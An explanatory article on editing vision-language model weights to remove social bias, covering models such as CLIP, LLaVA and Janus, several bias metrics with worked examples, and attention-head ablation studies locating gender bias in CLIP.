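# Removing social bias from vision-language models by editing their weights, and testing whether it is gone

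## What is social bias in a vision-language model, and what does editing it out mean?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that processes both images and text. People use VLMs to search photograph collections, write captions and answer questions about pictures. Developers train them on very large collections of images and text, much of it from the web, and the models learn the social stereotypes in that material. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight in favour of or against a person or group, "usually in a way considered to be unfair". The weight is unfair when it is based on a protected attribute, a social characteristic such as gender, race or age that should not affect the output in question.

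A trained model consists of weights, which are stored numbers set by training. When it processes an input, it computes more numbers, called activations, which last only for that run. Editing a bias out means changing some of the weights (a weight edit) so that the stereotyped behaviour disappears and everything else stays the same. This definition doesn't specify which behaviour must disappear, and researchers who report a successful edit often mean different things by success.

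### Two kinds of model

A dual-encoder model has one network for images and another for text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Each network turns its input into a vector, and the angle between the two vectors gives a score for how well the image and text match. CLIP can search a collection of images by ranking them by this score. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the top results for "a photo of a CEO" skew male. CLIP can also use the score to classify a photograph, for example by comparing it with the phrases "a doctor" and "a nurse" and choosing the better match.

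A generative VLM, such as LLaVA or InternVL2, writes text. An image encoder (CLIP's, in the case of LLaVA) extracts features from the picture, a connecting layer converts them into vectors a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer. Given a photograph and the question "Can this person lead a team?", the model assigns a probability to "yes", and that probability can differ between men and women. Some newer systems, such as Janus and BAGEL, use one shared backbone for text, image understanding and image generation.

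A generative VLM can therefore inherit stereotypes from two places. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models and found that versions of LLaVA-1.6 differed widely in how strongly they tied occupations to gender. The two versions built on the language model Vicuna were among the least biased of all 22, while two built on other language models were among the most biased. The researchers thought the language model was the likely cause of this difference.

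### The parts an edit can touch

In a dual-encoder model, an edit can change the image encoder or the text encoder. In a generative VLM, it can change the image encoder, the connecting layer or the language model. Most of these encoders and language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, and an edit can also target a specific part of a layer.

The image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a common version of CLIP, cuts a picture into 256 patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one for a summary position. In every layer, attention heads and MLP neurons compute something from these vectors and add the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from the patches that show a stethoscope to the summary position. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a single number from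 the vector there and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

Because everything enters by addition, the final image vector is itself a sum:

image vector = P(starting vector) + Σ P(attention output of each layer) + Σ P(MLP output of each layer)

Here P is the matrix that maps the encoder's internal vectors into CLIP's shared image-text space. Each attention output splits further into contributions from 16 heads, so the 24 layers have 384 heads. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) used this sum to describe individual heads in words and found that some have specific roles. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to gender and age.

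One head's contribution is P(Σ αᵢWzᵢ), summed over positions i. The vector zᵢ is what the stream holds at position i, and αᵢ is how strongly the head attends to that position. Both are activations and change with every picture. W is a stored matrix that stays the same for every picture, and a weight edit changes it. The parts are less independent than the formula suggests, because changing an early head alters the input to everything after it. An and colleagues also point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so deleting it to remove one can damage the others.

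### Four harms

Image retrieval can be skewed. When Lee and colleagues queried CLIP on a set of face photographs, the top three results for "photo of a smart person" were all men, and the top three for "photo of a dumb person" were all women. Three pictures per query are only an illustration. Neither query has a correct answer, so anyone measuring the skew must first choose what share of the results each group should have.

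When a task has a correct answer, a biased model may have a higher error rate for one group than for another. Yasser and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-L/14 mislabels female doctors as nurses far more often than it does male doctors. A search engine built on the model could return equal numbers of men and women for "doctor" and still mislabel more of the women when it classifies images one at a time.

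A model can also attribute traits to people without any evidence in the picture. Girrbach and colleagues filtered out photographs with occupational clues and asked their 22 models about skills that a photograph can't show. The models associated "lead" and "work under pressure" more with men, and "multitask" and "communicate effectively" more with women. They seldom chose "unsure", although the prompt offered it.

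A model can often make unsupported inferences about people without treating groups unequally. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight VLMs on face photographs with questions about hiring, law enforcement and health care. For many of these questions, "Cannot tell" was the only justified answer. Llama-3.2-Vision gave some other answer to 99% of those, the highest rate of the eight models, but its rate varied by only 0.7 percentage points between groups, the smallest gap. Judged by that gap alone, it would rank as the fairest model.

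Finally, two people who match in everything but the protected attribute can receive different descriptions. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used 171,000 synthetic images in matched sets. The images in each set showed the same occupation in a near-identical scene and were meant to differ only in perceived race, gender or body type. They collected over 57 million responses, mostly from LLaVA and its relatives. Toxicity usually differed little within a set. But among the sets with the largest differences where gender and body type varied, the image of an obese person drew the most toxic text 60 to 80% of the time. The image generator may have changed more than the intended attributes, which would make the comparisons less reliable.

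Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, used real photographs instead of synthetic faces. They attached a photograph as if it showed the user, then asked for a story about an imaginary person. In all 20 models, the character's traits varied with the user's demographics. For example, mechanics appeared more often for men and nurses more often for women. On a scale from 0 (no gender difference) to 100 (the maximum), GPT-5 scored 14.5 and InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0. GPT-5 had refused between 49 and 97% of the prompts in four older benchmarks, most of which ask directly about the person in the picture. A model can evidently refuse to guess whether someone is a CEO or a secretary and still associate gender with occupation.

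### Three goals that are easily confused

Someone removing gender bias may want the model to be unable to recognise gender at all. In *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) have a similar aim for perceived race and physical appearance. They want LLaVA-1.5 to avoid writing about these attributes "or even representing them internally". Their method cut mentions of race on real photographs by roughly 57 to 65%, depending on who or what counted them, but fewer mentions in the model's writing are only weak evidence that its internal representation of race has changed.

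A different aim is to keep the model's ability to recognize an attribute such as gender but remove its link to occupation or character. The models that Girrbach and colleagues tested agree with human annotators about gender in at least 95% of photographs. On this view, that ability is acceptable, and the bias lies in what the model infers from gender. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea geometrically. It subtracts the activations for "female CEO" from those for "male CEO", and does the same for "female nurse" and "male nurse". If the model represented gender independently of occupation, the two differences would be the same. In Janus, such differences deviate from their average by about 30 degrees. The researchers treat the average as legitimate knowledge of the attribute and the deviation, after filtering out ordinary differences in content,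 as the stereotype. This assumption is questionable, because a prejudice that applied equally to men in every occupation would be part of the average and would not be removed.

The target chosen for an edit may also fit its aim badly. Girrbach and colleagues fine-tuned models to give "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each, which removes the difference between men and women. But a model that met this target exactly would never answer "unsure", the only answer Khazaie and colleagues would accept to most such questions.

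The remaining aim is to equalise errors. In the version known as equality of odds, a classifier must satisfy

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

where Y is the true label, Ŷ the prediction and Z the protected attribute. Of all the people who really are doctors, the model must label the same fraction correctly in each group, and likewise for those who are not. The formula is silent on what the model represents internally. A model can recognise gender perfectly and satisfy it. A model blind to gender can violate it, if, say, the female doctors in the test photographs wear scrubs more often than the male ones. And since the formula concerns equality only, an edit that makes the model worse at recognising male doctors can satisfy it too.

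### Why blindness to gender can do damage

*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two captions from LLaVA-1.5. One describes a skateboarder as "a young man", although the person's gender is unclear in the picture. The other describes a woman talking on her phone. The method changes "young man" to "person" and keeps "woman", because it removes the gender component only where the gender signal falls below a threshold. Removing the component from both captions would have changed both descriptions to "a person".

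A reader who can see the photograph would lose little if the caption left out gender. Blind people rely on alt text, a written description that screen-reader software reads aloud, and may have no other information about the image. According to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021), Facebook has generated alt text automatically since 2016, and its policy is to leave out gender. The same system kept "beard" and "jewelry", from which a listener can guess a person's gender. Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020 because, it said, nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance.

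Many users want image descriptions to include information such as race and gender. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users, each of whom was also a person of colour, Indigenous, non-binary or transgender. They wanted more detail about people's appearance than they were getting, though not in every description, and they worried about AI systems mislabelling people. Microsoft describes research in which people's interest in a photograph's details depended on where they found it. One participant gave the example of wanting to know the race and gender of board members pictured on an employer's website. Gender can also be central to what a picture shows. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that tags marching women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street".

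Google's reason still matters. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) lists imposing identity categories on people without their consent as one harm, and failing to recognise members of a group as another. A captioning service has to weigh these harms case by case, which it can do only if its model still recognises the attribute. An edit that erased gender from the weights would take that choice away from every later user of that copy of the model.

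### Weight edits and the alternatives

| Intervention | What changes | Does it persist in a released copy of the weights? | Can whoever runs the model leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Selected stored weights | Yes | Only by restoring or retraining the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Many stored weights, or a small add-on module | Yes, unless the add-on ships separately | Only if the add-on is separate |
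| Activation intervention | Numbers inside the network during a run | No | Yes |
| Change to output embeddings | The vectors that an encoder returns | No | Yes |
| Prompt instruction | The text of the request | No | Yes |

Fine-tuning is the method most similar to weight editing. It continues training on new examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change, whereas an editor usually chooses the target first. The add-on in the table is typically a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to a large weight matrix. Users can merge the adapter permanently into the weights or keep it as a separate file that they can switch off.

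A weight edit and an activation intervention can have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose a component adds the vector Wx to the residual stream, and u is a unit vector that carries the stereotype. An activation intervention computes Wx and then removes its part along u, which gives (I − uuᵀ)(Wx). A weight edit replaces W with (I − uuᵀ)W, so the component produces the same vector directly. Lin, Yuan and colleagues store the projected matrices in Janus and BAGEL. Ratzlaff and colleagues use similar arithmetic to remove directions at run time in LLaVA-1.5, so a user who downloads that model without the extra code gets the original behaviour.

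Labels in the literature are a poor guide to which methods edit weights. An and colleagues list pruning, which deletes weights, among "test-time" approaches, and Lin, Yuan and colleagues use "post-hoc editing" for both their own stored projection and methods that steer activations during a run. Where the change is stored is a safer guide. An and colleagues' own method attaches an extra network to CLIP or InternVL2 and switches off some of that network's features. The original weights don't change, so removing the extra network also removes the debiasing.

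The persistence of a weight edit matters most for open models, because anyone can download them and run them as they like. A developer who offers a model only through a web service can enforce a prompt or a run-time intervention on every request. Outsiders can reword prompts to GPT-5 or filter its answers, but they can't edit its weights, because only OpenAI has access to them. Published editing experiments therefore mostly use open models of modest size, such as CLIP, LLaVA, InternVL2 and Janus. Hirota and colleagues found less bias in GPT-5 than in the open models and suggested continuous monitoring and improvement by the developer as a possible reason, but they couldn't inspect the model to check.

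## How is the bias measured before and after an edit?

To check whether an edit worked, researchers run the same test on the original and edited models and compare the scores. The eight scores below measure different harms, so a model can improve on one and get worse on another. All eight depend only on the model's outputs, so checking whether a model still represents gender internally requires a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations.

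| Score | What it compares | Harm it can detect | Does it show which group the model favours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew | Each group's share of the top search results with a chosen target share | Skewed retrieval | No |
| Demographic parity gap | How often each group receives a label | Unequal labelling | Yes, if reported with its sign |
| Cramér's V | The labels that each group receives, usually within one true class | Unequal errors | No |
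| MeanAbsSkew | Each group's share of a predicted label with its true share | Distorted labelling | No |
| Significant-difference share | The average probability of "yes" for men and for women, trait by trait | Unsupported traits attributed unequally | No, but the averages behind it do |
| Ambiguous-question accuracy | The model's answers with "cannot be determined" | Unsupported inferences | No |
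| VisoGender gap | Accuracy in choosing "his" and "her" | Unequal errors | Yes, if reported with its sign |
| Counterfactual distance | The meaning of answers to counterfactual pairs | Different descriptions of matched people | No |

### MaxSkew

MaxSkew measures how far the top k search results depart from a target mix:

Skew of group A = ln(share of A in the top k / target share of A)

MaxSkew = the largest skew of any group

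Suppose the top 100 results for "a photo of a CEO" show 70 men and 30 women, and the target is half and half. The skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for women. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.34. A score of 0 means that every group has its target share. Seventy women and 30 men would also give 0.34, so the score doesn't show which group is overrepresented. It also doesn't measure whether the pictures match the query, so 50 male and 50 female plumbers would score 0 for "CEO".

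The highest possible score depends on the number of groups. With equal targets, it is ln 2 = 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) measured CLIP ViT-B/16 on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled with two genders and seven ethnic groups. They got 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race, and described the racial bias as more than twice as large. As a share of the maximum, however, the gender score is slightly higher (34% against 28%). Some researchers, including An and colleagues, multiply the score by 100, so 0.233 becomes 23.3.

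Short result lists produce high MaxSkew scores by chance. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VisoGender*, searched with gender-neutral captions such as "the doctor and their patient". For each of 23 occupations they had 20 candidate photographs of two people, and in half of them the person doing the job looked like a man to the annotators. CLIP's average MaxSkew was 0.27 for the top five results and 0.18 for the top ten. But five results can't split evenly, and shuffling the photographs at random would give averages of about 0.28 and 0.15, so these scores are almost no evidence of bias. The researchers also reported a more informative signed score, which measures the surplus of men and would average 0 in a random shuffle. It was 0.16 for the top ten, so CLIP did favour men. Berg and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the top 1,000 of about 11,000 faces.

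Berg and colleagues also report NDKL, which compares the actual mix with the target at every list length and gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It removes the need to choose k but doesn't show the direction of the bias either. The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether debiasing worked. Berg and colleagues trained a short sequence of vectors, placed before each text query, to reduce CLIP's gender bias on FairFace. When they tested it on another set of faces, MaxSkew was 37% lower than before and NDKL was 17% higher. Both scores were close to zero on that set before debiasing, so the absolute changes were small.

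### The parity gap and Cramér's V

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a label:

gap = Pr(label | man) − Pr(label | woman)

If a model labels 40 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women as nurses, the gap between the two rates is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. The gap is negative because women receive the label more often, though many researchers drop the sign. The calculation doesn't use who really is a nurse, so the gap can be the same for a model that mislabels people and one that correctly labels a group with more nurses.

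Lin, Yuan and colleagues use a related score for pictures that a model generates. For S groups with shares pᵢ, it is

parity score = 1 − ½ Σ|pᵢ − 1/S| / (1 − 1/S)

On this measure, 1 means an even mix and 0 means that every picture shows the same group. A split of 70 to 30 scores 0.6. Before any edit, Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.25 for gender, which corresponds to a split of roughly 88 to 12. The score does not show which gender is in the majority. The measure also relies on another program, DeepFace, to judge the gender of each generated face.

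Cramér's V measures how strongly the predicted label depends on the group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It starts from a table with one row per group and one column per predicted label:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

V = √(χ² / (N × (m − 1)))

N is the number of pictures, and m is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. The expected counts are those that would occur if the label were unrelated to the group. In the nurse example, 120 of 200 people receive the label, so the expected counts in each group are 60 people with the label and 40 without it. The observed counts are 40 and 80 with the label, and 60 and 20 without it, so all four differ from the expected counts by 20. This gives χ² = 2 × 400/60 + 2 × 400/40 = 33.3 and V = √(33.3/200) = 0.41. V divides χ² by N because χ² grows with the size of the test set even when the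 bias stays the same.

Yasser and colleagues calculate V separately for each true occupation, so it measures how unequal the model's errors are between women and men. V doesn't show which gender the model misclassifies more often, so a reader also needs the rates for each. Among real doctors, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled 78.2% of the women and 39.4% of the men as nurses, and V was 0.40. Among real nurses, V was 0.45, but the model misclassified men more often, recognising only 44.9% of them as nurses, compared with 83.1% of the women.

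V can also be 0 for a very poor classifier, such as one that labels 80% of doctors as nurses regardless of gender. The measure can also leave out small groups. Yasser and colleagues required at least 20 pictures per group within an occupation, and none of their 42 occupations had that many pictures of non-binary people, so their V for gender covers only men and women.

### MeanAbsSkew and the choice of target

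MeanAbsSkew replaces the chosen target with the true mix in the test set:

MeanAbsSkew = average of |ln(group's share of those predicted to have the label / group's share of those who truly have it)|

The average covers all groups and labels. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the signed value, which shows whether a model gives a group the label too often or too rarely. Lin, Yuan and colleagues take the absolute value, which removes this direction.

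Suppose that 80 of the 100 nurses in a test set are women. No model can then score 0 on both MeanAbsSkew, which compares each gender's predicted share with its true share, and MaxSkew, which here compares predicted shares with a 50/50 target. A perfect classifier picks exactly these 100 people, so its MeanAbsSkew is ln(1) = 0, but its MaxSkew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If an edit makes the model pick 50 women and 50 men, MaxSkew falls to 0, but MeanAbsSkew rises to 0.69, the average of |ln(0.5/0.8)| = 0.47 and |ln(0.5/0.2)| = 0.92.

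The appropriate score depends on what the label means. Berg and colleagues apply equal targets only to queries they think should have nothing to do with demographics, such as "a good person". They accept that a search for 19th-century dockworkers should return mostly men. The choice is harder for present-day occupations. Someone choosing a picture for a careers brochure may want an even mix of nurses, whereas someone sorting a hospital's photographs needs the model to label the actual nurses correctly.

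The conflict disappears if the test set is balanced. Cheng and colleagues built such a set from synthetic pictures, covering 18 concepts including "compassionate", "belligerent" and "good student". But for a concept like "good student", the true label is just the phrase used to generate the picture. A model scores well by matching how the image generator depicts a good student, which may be a stereotype too.

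MeanAbsSkew also misses some errors, because it compares shares and not individuals. A model that finds only 40 of the 80 female nurses and 10 of the 20 male nurses scores 0. When a group is small, a few errors have a large effect on the score. If women's share of the predicted nurses rises from the true 80% to 90%, the skew is only 0.12 for women but −0.69 for men, and the average of the absolute values is 0.41.

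Cheng and colleagues' MaxSkew@C is the largest skew for each concept, averaged over concepts, with the true shares as targets. Despite the similar name, it isn't comparable with the MaxSkew that Berg, An and their colleagues report for CLIP's search results.

### Traits that a photograph can't show

For each trait they asked about, Girrbach and colleagues compared a model's average probability of "yes" for photographs of men with that for women, using a t-test:

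t = (μₘ − μ_w) / √(sₘ²/nₘ + s_w²/n_w)

Here μ is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n the number of photographs. The score is the share of traits for which the difference is significant at p < 0.001.

Suppose the average for "can lead a team" is 0.62 over 500 photographs of men and 0.58 over 500 of women, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. Then t = 0.04/0.0063 = 6.3. With this many photographs, a t beyond about 3.3 is significant, so the skill counts toward the bias score. If 12 of 21 skills show a significant difference, the score is 12/21 = 0.57. With only 20 photographs of men and 20 of women, the same averages and standard deviation would give t = 1.3, and the skill wouldn't count. The score therefore depends on the size of the test set as well as on the model.

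All 22 models showed a significant difference for more than 65% of the personality traits, and two, Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA, reached 95%, or 19 of the 20 traits. The averages behind this count show the direction of the differences. For example, the models linked "moody" and "arrogant" more with men. The count alone would be the same if every difference were reversed, or if an edit halved each difference but left it significant. A model that answered "yes, arrogant" with a probability of 0.9 for everybody would score 0, even though it had no evidence about anyone.

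### Questions that should go unanswered

Ambiguous-question accuracy does detect such unsupported answers. *SB-Bench* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) pairs pictures with questions adapted from BBQ, a text-only bias benchmark. *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (2024) gives a typical BBQ-style question, in which a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab with an app and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is "can't be determined". Accuracy is the share of such questions for which the model chooses that answer, so a model that chooses it for 84 out of 100 has an accuracy of 0.84.

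An and colleagues graded InternVL2-8B's answers to SB-Bench in two ways. When they used a fixed rule to match answers, the model scored 84% on gender questions and 43% on age questions. When they used another language model, Phi-4, as the grader, it scored 86% and 50%. Changing the grader raised the age score by seven points, while their debiasing method, at its usual strength, raised it by two to four. Scores from before and after an edit are therefore comparable only if the same grader is used for both.

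A high score has at least three possible causes (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026, *Melange*). The model may be free of the stereotype, it may avoid committing to an answer on any question, or it may see too poorly to tell the people apart. The researchers tested 23 open models on synthetic pictures of two people and checked the vision of seven with questions such as which person looked wealthier. All seven answered at least 90% of these correctly, and leaving out the pictures that a model had misread barely changed its bias score. LLaVA-OneVision-7B identified the right person 93% of the time but chose "unknown" for only 8% of the ambiguous questions. This check is worth repeating after an edit, because the edit might damage the model's vision.

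A test can rule out general evasiveness only if some of its questions have a definite answer. In the cab example, adding a sentence that says the grandson was struggling with the app makes "grandson" the correct answer. A model that always answers "can't be determined" gets 100% of the ambiguous questions right and none of the others. *Melange* has no questions with a definite answer, so it can't detect such a model.

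Accuracy doesn't show direction, but BBQ's bias score does:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 ambiguous questions correctly, and 15 of its 20 wrong answers fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10. A negative score would mean that most of its wrong answers contradicted the stereotype. Suppose that after an edit it answers 95 correctly and all five wrong answers fit the stereotype. The score falls to 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 because the model makes fewer unsupported guesses, even though a larger share of them is stereotyped. The score combines the error rate with the share of errors that fit the stereotype, so it helps to report both.

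The wording of the questions also matters. BBQ asks two opposite questions about each situation, for example who is out of touch with modern times and who is up to date. A model that follows a stereotype changes its answer when the question is reversed. *BharatBBQ* (2025) points out that a model that answers "the man" to both questions may just prefer that word. In a study by Rezaei and colleagues, counting how often the models chose the stereotyped group, regardless of which question was asked, gave 50%, which looks like chance. Scoring each question against its own stereotyped answer showed that 77% of the answers that named a person fitted the stereotype.

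Their results also show why testing an edited VLM only on text isn't enough. The share of "unknown" answers was 0.29 lower on average when the models saw pictures than when they read the same situations as text. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best text score of all 23 models, 0.96, but scored 0.54 with pictures.

### Choosing "his" or "her"

VisoGender has 690 photographs of people at work. The model must choose between captions such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". Since the photograph settles the answer (at least as the annotators perceived the person's gender), this is a test of unequal errors:

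gap = accuracy for men − accuracy for women

If a model gets 45 of 50 men and 40 of 50 women right, the gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10.

When only one person was in the picture, CLIP chose correctly 92% of the time, with a gap of −0.14. In pictures of a man and a woman together, its accuracy fell to 36% and the gap widened to −0.35. BLIP-2, a captioning model, reached 60% on those pictures, with a gap of +0.09. CLIP's negative gaps mean it was better at recognising women than men in these jobs, even though it ranked pictures of men higher in the search test. An edit that pushed CLIP towards men could therefore close its pronoun gap while making its search results more skewed.

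A broken model can also have a small gap. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of debiasing CLIP ViT-B/32 and reported the gap without its sign. On pictures of two people, the original model had a gap of 0.30 and an average accuracy of 56%. Two of the altered versions had the same gap, 0.08, but very different accuracy, which the gap alone does not show. The version made by fine-tuning the image encoder on faces that contradict stereotypes had an accuracy of 58%. The version made by subtracting from the text encoder a weight change learned from stereotyped examples chose the right pronoun 6% of the time, far less often than by guessing.

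### The distance between two answers

Free text has no fixed set of labels to count. Lin, Yuan and colleagues instead ask Janus-Pro and BAGEL to describe, say, a male CEO and a female CEO, several times each. Sentence-BERT, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts each answer into a vector. The researchers average the vectors for each group and compute

distance = 1 − cos(average vector for men, average vector for women)

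If the two averages were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the distance 0.2. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

The score doesn't separate unfair differences from harmless ones. The original Janus-Pro generated text stating that many female CEOs are mothers who balance work and home, but nothing similar about male CEOs. That difference adds to the distance, but so does the harmless statement that a female CEO is a woman. A distance of 0 is therefore the wrong goal for anyone who wants the model to keep describing gender. The score also doesn't show who is disadvantaged by a difference, and a model that generated the same insulting text about all CEOs would score 0.

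Interpreting a change in distance also requires a benchmark. For gender, editing Janus-Pro's weights reduced the distance from 0.16 to 0.15. As a benchmark, the researchers used prompts that people had designed to produce balanced results, and these brought the distance to 0.13. The edit achieved about a third of that improvement, although this fraction is uncertain because the distances are rounded to two decimals.

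### Why a utility score has to accompany the bias score

A model that ignores its input has no parity gap, no significant differences and no distance between its answers. Berg and colleagues warn that training a model only to remove bias can lead to this trivial solution, in which every picture gets the same score for every query. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP this way, it became much less accurate and more biased. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of everyday objects and animals, dropped from 66.5% to 6.6%. Its MaxSkew rose from 0.233 to 0.688, just below the maximum of 0.693, which means that nearly all of the top 1,000 faces had the same gender.

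Accuracy usually declines gradually as an edit gets stronger. An and colleagues can vary the strength of their intervention on CLIP's image encoder. At full strength, the bias score MaxSkew (times 100) fell from 18.8 to 10.6, but accuracy on ImageNette, a test with only ten easy classes, fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. At 60% strength, MaxSkew was 14.2 and accuracy was 97.5%. Full strength would look like the better choice if only MaxSkew were reported.

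The utility test has to suit the model's job. Researchers typically test CLIP on image classification and ordinary image search, and generative VLMs on general question sets such as MME. Lin, Yuan and colleagues measure text quality by perplexity, which is low when GPT-2, a separate language model, can easily predict the text. Fluent but false answers can have low perplexity, so perplexity is a weak test of whether an edited model still describes pictures correctly.

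General tests can also fail to show that an edit has removed a model's ability to recognise the attribute. A CLIP model that could no longer recognise gender might still classify the objects in ImageNette as well as before. Researchers who want to keep that ability can test the edited model with the gender-recognition check that Girrbach and colleagues ran on their unedited models.

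## Where does the bias sit, and what happens when that part is switched off?

To remove a bias by changing a few weights, researchers must first find which weights contribute to it. They usually begin with an ablation, in which they switch off one part of the model and repeat the bias test. If the score changes, the biased behaviour depended in some way on that part.

Two common ways to switch a part off are zero ablation and mean ablation. Suppose an attention head raises the score for "nurse" by 0.5 when a picture shows a woman and by 0.1 when it shows a man. Zero ablation removes both boosts, which also lowers "nurse" relative to every other label. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over all pictures. If half of them show women, the head adds 0.3 every time, so "nurse" keeps its average boost but the difference between women and men disappears.

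### Finding suspect heads in CLIP

Yasser and colleagues used mean ablation to look for gender and age bias in the image encoder of an open version of CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on the public dataset LAION-2B. They tested it on FACET, a set of photographs annotated with each person's occupation, apparent gender and apparent age. They dropped ten classes, such as "patient" and "student", that attracted many wrong predictions, which left 42 occupations and 25,416 images. The model named the right occupation for 64.3% of the images. Its predictions differed significantly between men and women in 19 occupations, and between age groups in seven.

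Each of the 384 heads adds one term to CLIP's image vector, and the search compares these terms directly with CLIP's text vectors. The researchers wrote five phrases for each occupation and each of six groups (male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older). The phrases for "female" included "woman", "feminine face" and "she". They averaged each concept's five text vectors into one reference vector, which required no labelled training pictures.

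For each head and occupation, they then averaged the head's contribution over all photographs of that occupation and computed its cosine similarity to the reference vectors. A head became a suspect if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation:

largest demographic similarity − second-largest demographic similarity > τ₁

similarity to the occupation > τ₂

All similarities are absolute values. The τ₁ condition selects heads that respond to one group in particular, and τ₂ excludes heads whose output is barely related to the occupation. Suppose a head's average output for doctors has a similarity of 0.12 to "female", 0.05 to the next closest group and 0.04 to "doctor". This head passes both conditions if τ₁ is 0.05 and τ₂ is 0.03.

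This comparison can't show that a head causes unequal errors. The average covers men and women together, so a head may resemble "female" for nurses because most of the photographed nurses are women. To test for causation, the researchers ablated each suspect head by replacing its term in the final sum with that term's mean, then classified all the pictures again. This measures only the head's direct contribution to the image vector, not any effect it has through later layers.

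### Four heads and the doctors

For gender, the search selected four heads, about 1% of the total, all in the last three layers. Switching them off lowered Cramér's V, averaged over the occupations with significant bias, from 0.381 to 0.362. Accuracy rose slightly, to 64.7%.

A 5% drop in V is small, but the effect was much larger for some occupations. The table shows the results for photographs of real doctors, 180 men and 179 women. L23H4 is head 4 in the last layer.

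| Heads switched off | V | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| L23H4 only | 0.237 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

Head L23H4 alone accounts for 87% of the reduction in V. With all four heads off, the number of women doctors labelled "nurse" fell from 140 to 99, while the number labelled "doctor" rose from 24 to 53. Most of those no longer labelled "nurse" were therefore labelled correctly, but about a dozen got another wrong label. The model still labelled women doctors "nurse" more often than "doctor", and roughly half of the original gap between women and men remained.

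The gain came with a fall of 5.4 percentage points in accuracy on pictures of nurses. Yasser and colleagues explain that the heads had made the model more likely to label a picture "nurse", which helped whenever the person was a nurse. Across the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, accuracy rose for 11, fell for seven and stayed the same for one.

The ablation had a different drawback for craftsmen. The model had often mistaken women in this class for sellers. The ablation raised the share of women it labelled correctly from 31.6% to 41.1%, but lowered the share of men from 41.5% to 38.6%. Because the photographs show 598 men and only 158 women, about 15 more women and 17 fewer men were labelled correctly. V fell from 0.279 to 0.220, although the total number of correct answers hardly changed.

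Yasser and colleagues present mean ablation as a diagnostic tool, not a way to debias a model. Switching off a head removes everything it contributes, including whatever helps the model recognise nurses. It can also shift errors from one group to another instead of removing them.

### Were these the right heads?

To check whether removing any four heads would change V a little, the researchers switched off four random heads, with the same number from each layer as in the suspect set, and repeated this ten times. V stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy fell slightly to 64.2%. The suspect heads are therefore unusual even among heads in the same layers.

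The choice of thresholds weakens this comparison. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of values for τ₁ and τ₂ and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. They ran this search on the same pictures they used to report the result. They acknowledge the risk of circularity, but point out that the search chose thresholds rather than individual heads and that the random control provides an independent check.

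In a separate analysis, they used Gandelsman and colleagues' method for describing heads in words. It searches 3,545 texts for the ones that best explain how a head's output varies between pictures. For L23H4, the results included "a photo of a woman" and the reference vector for "male".

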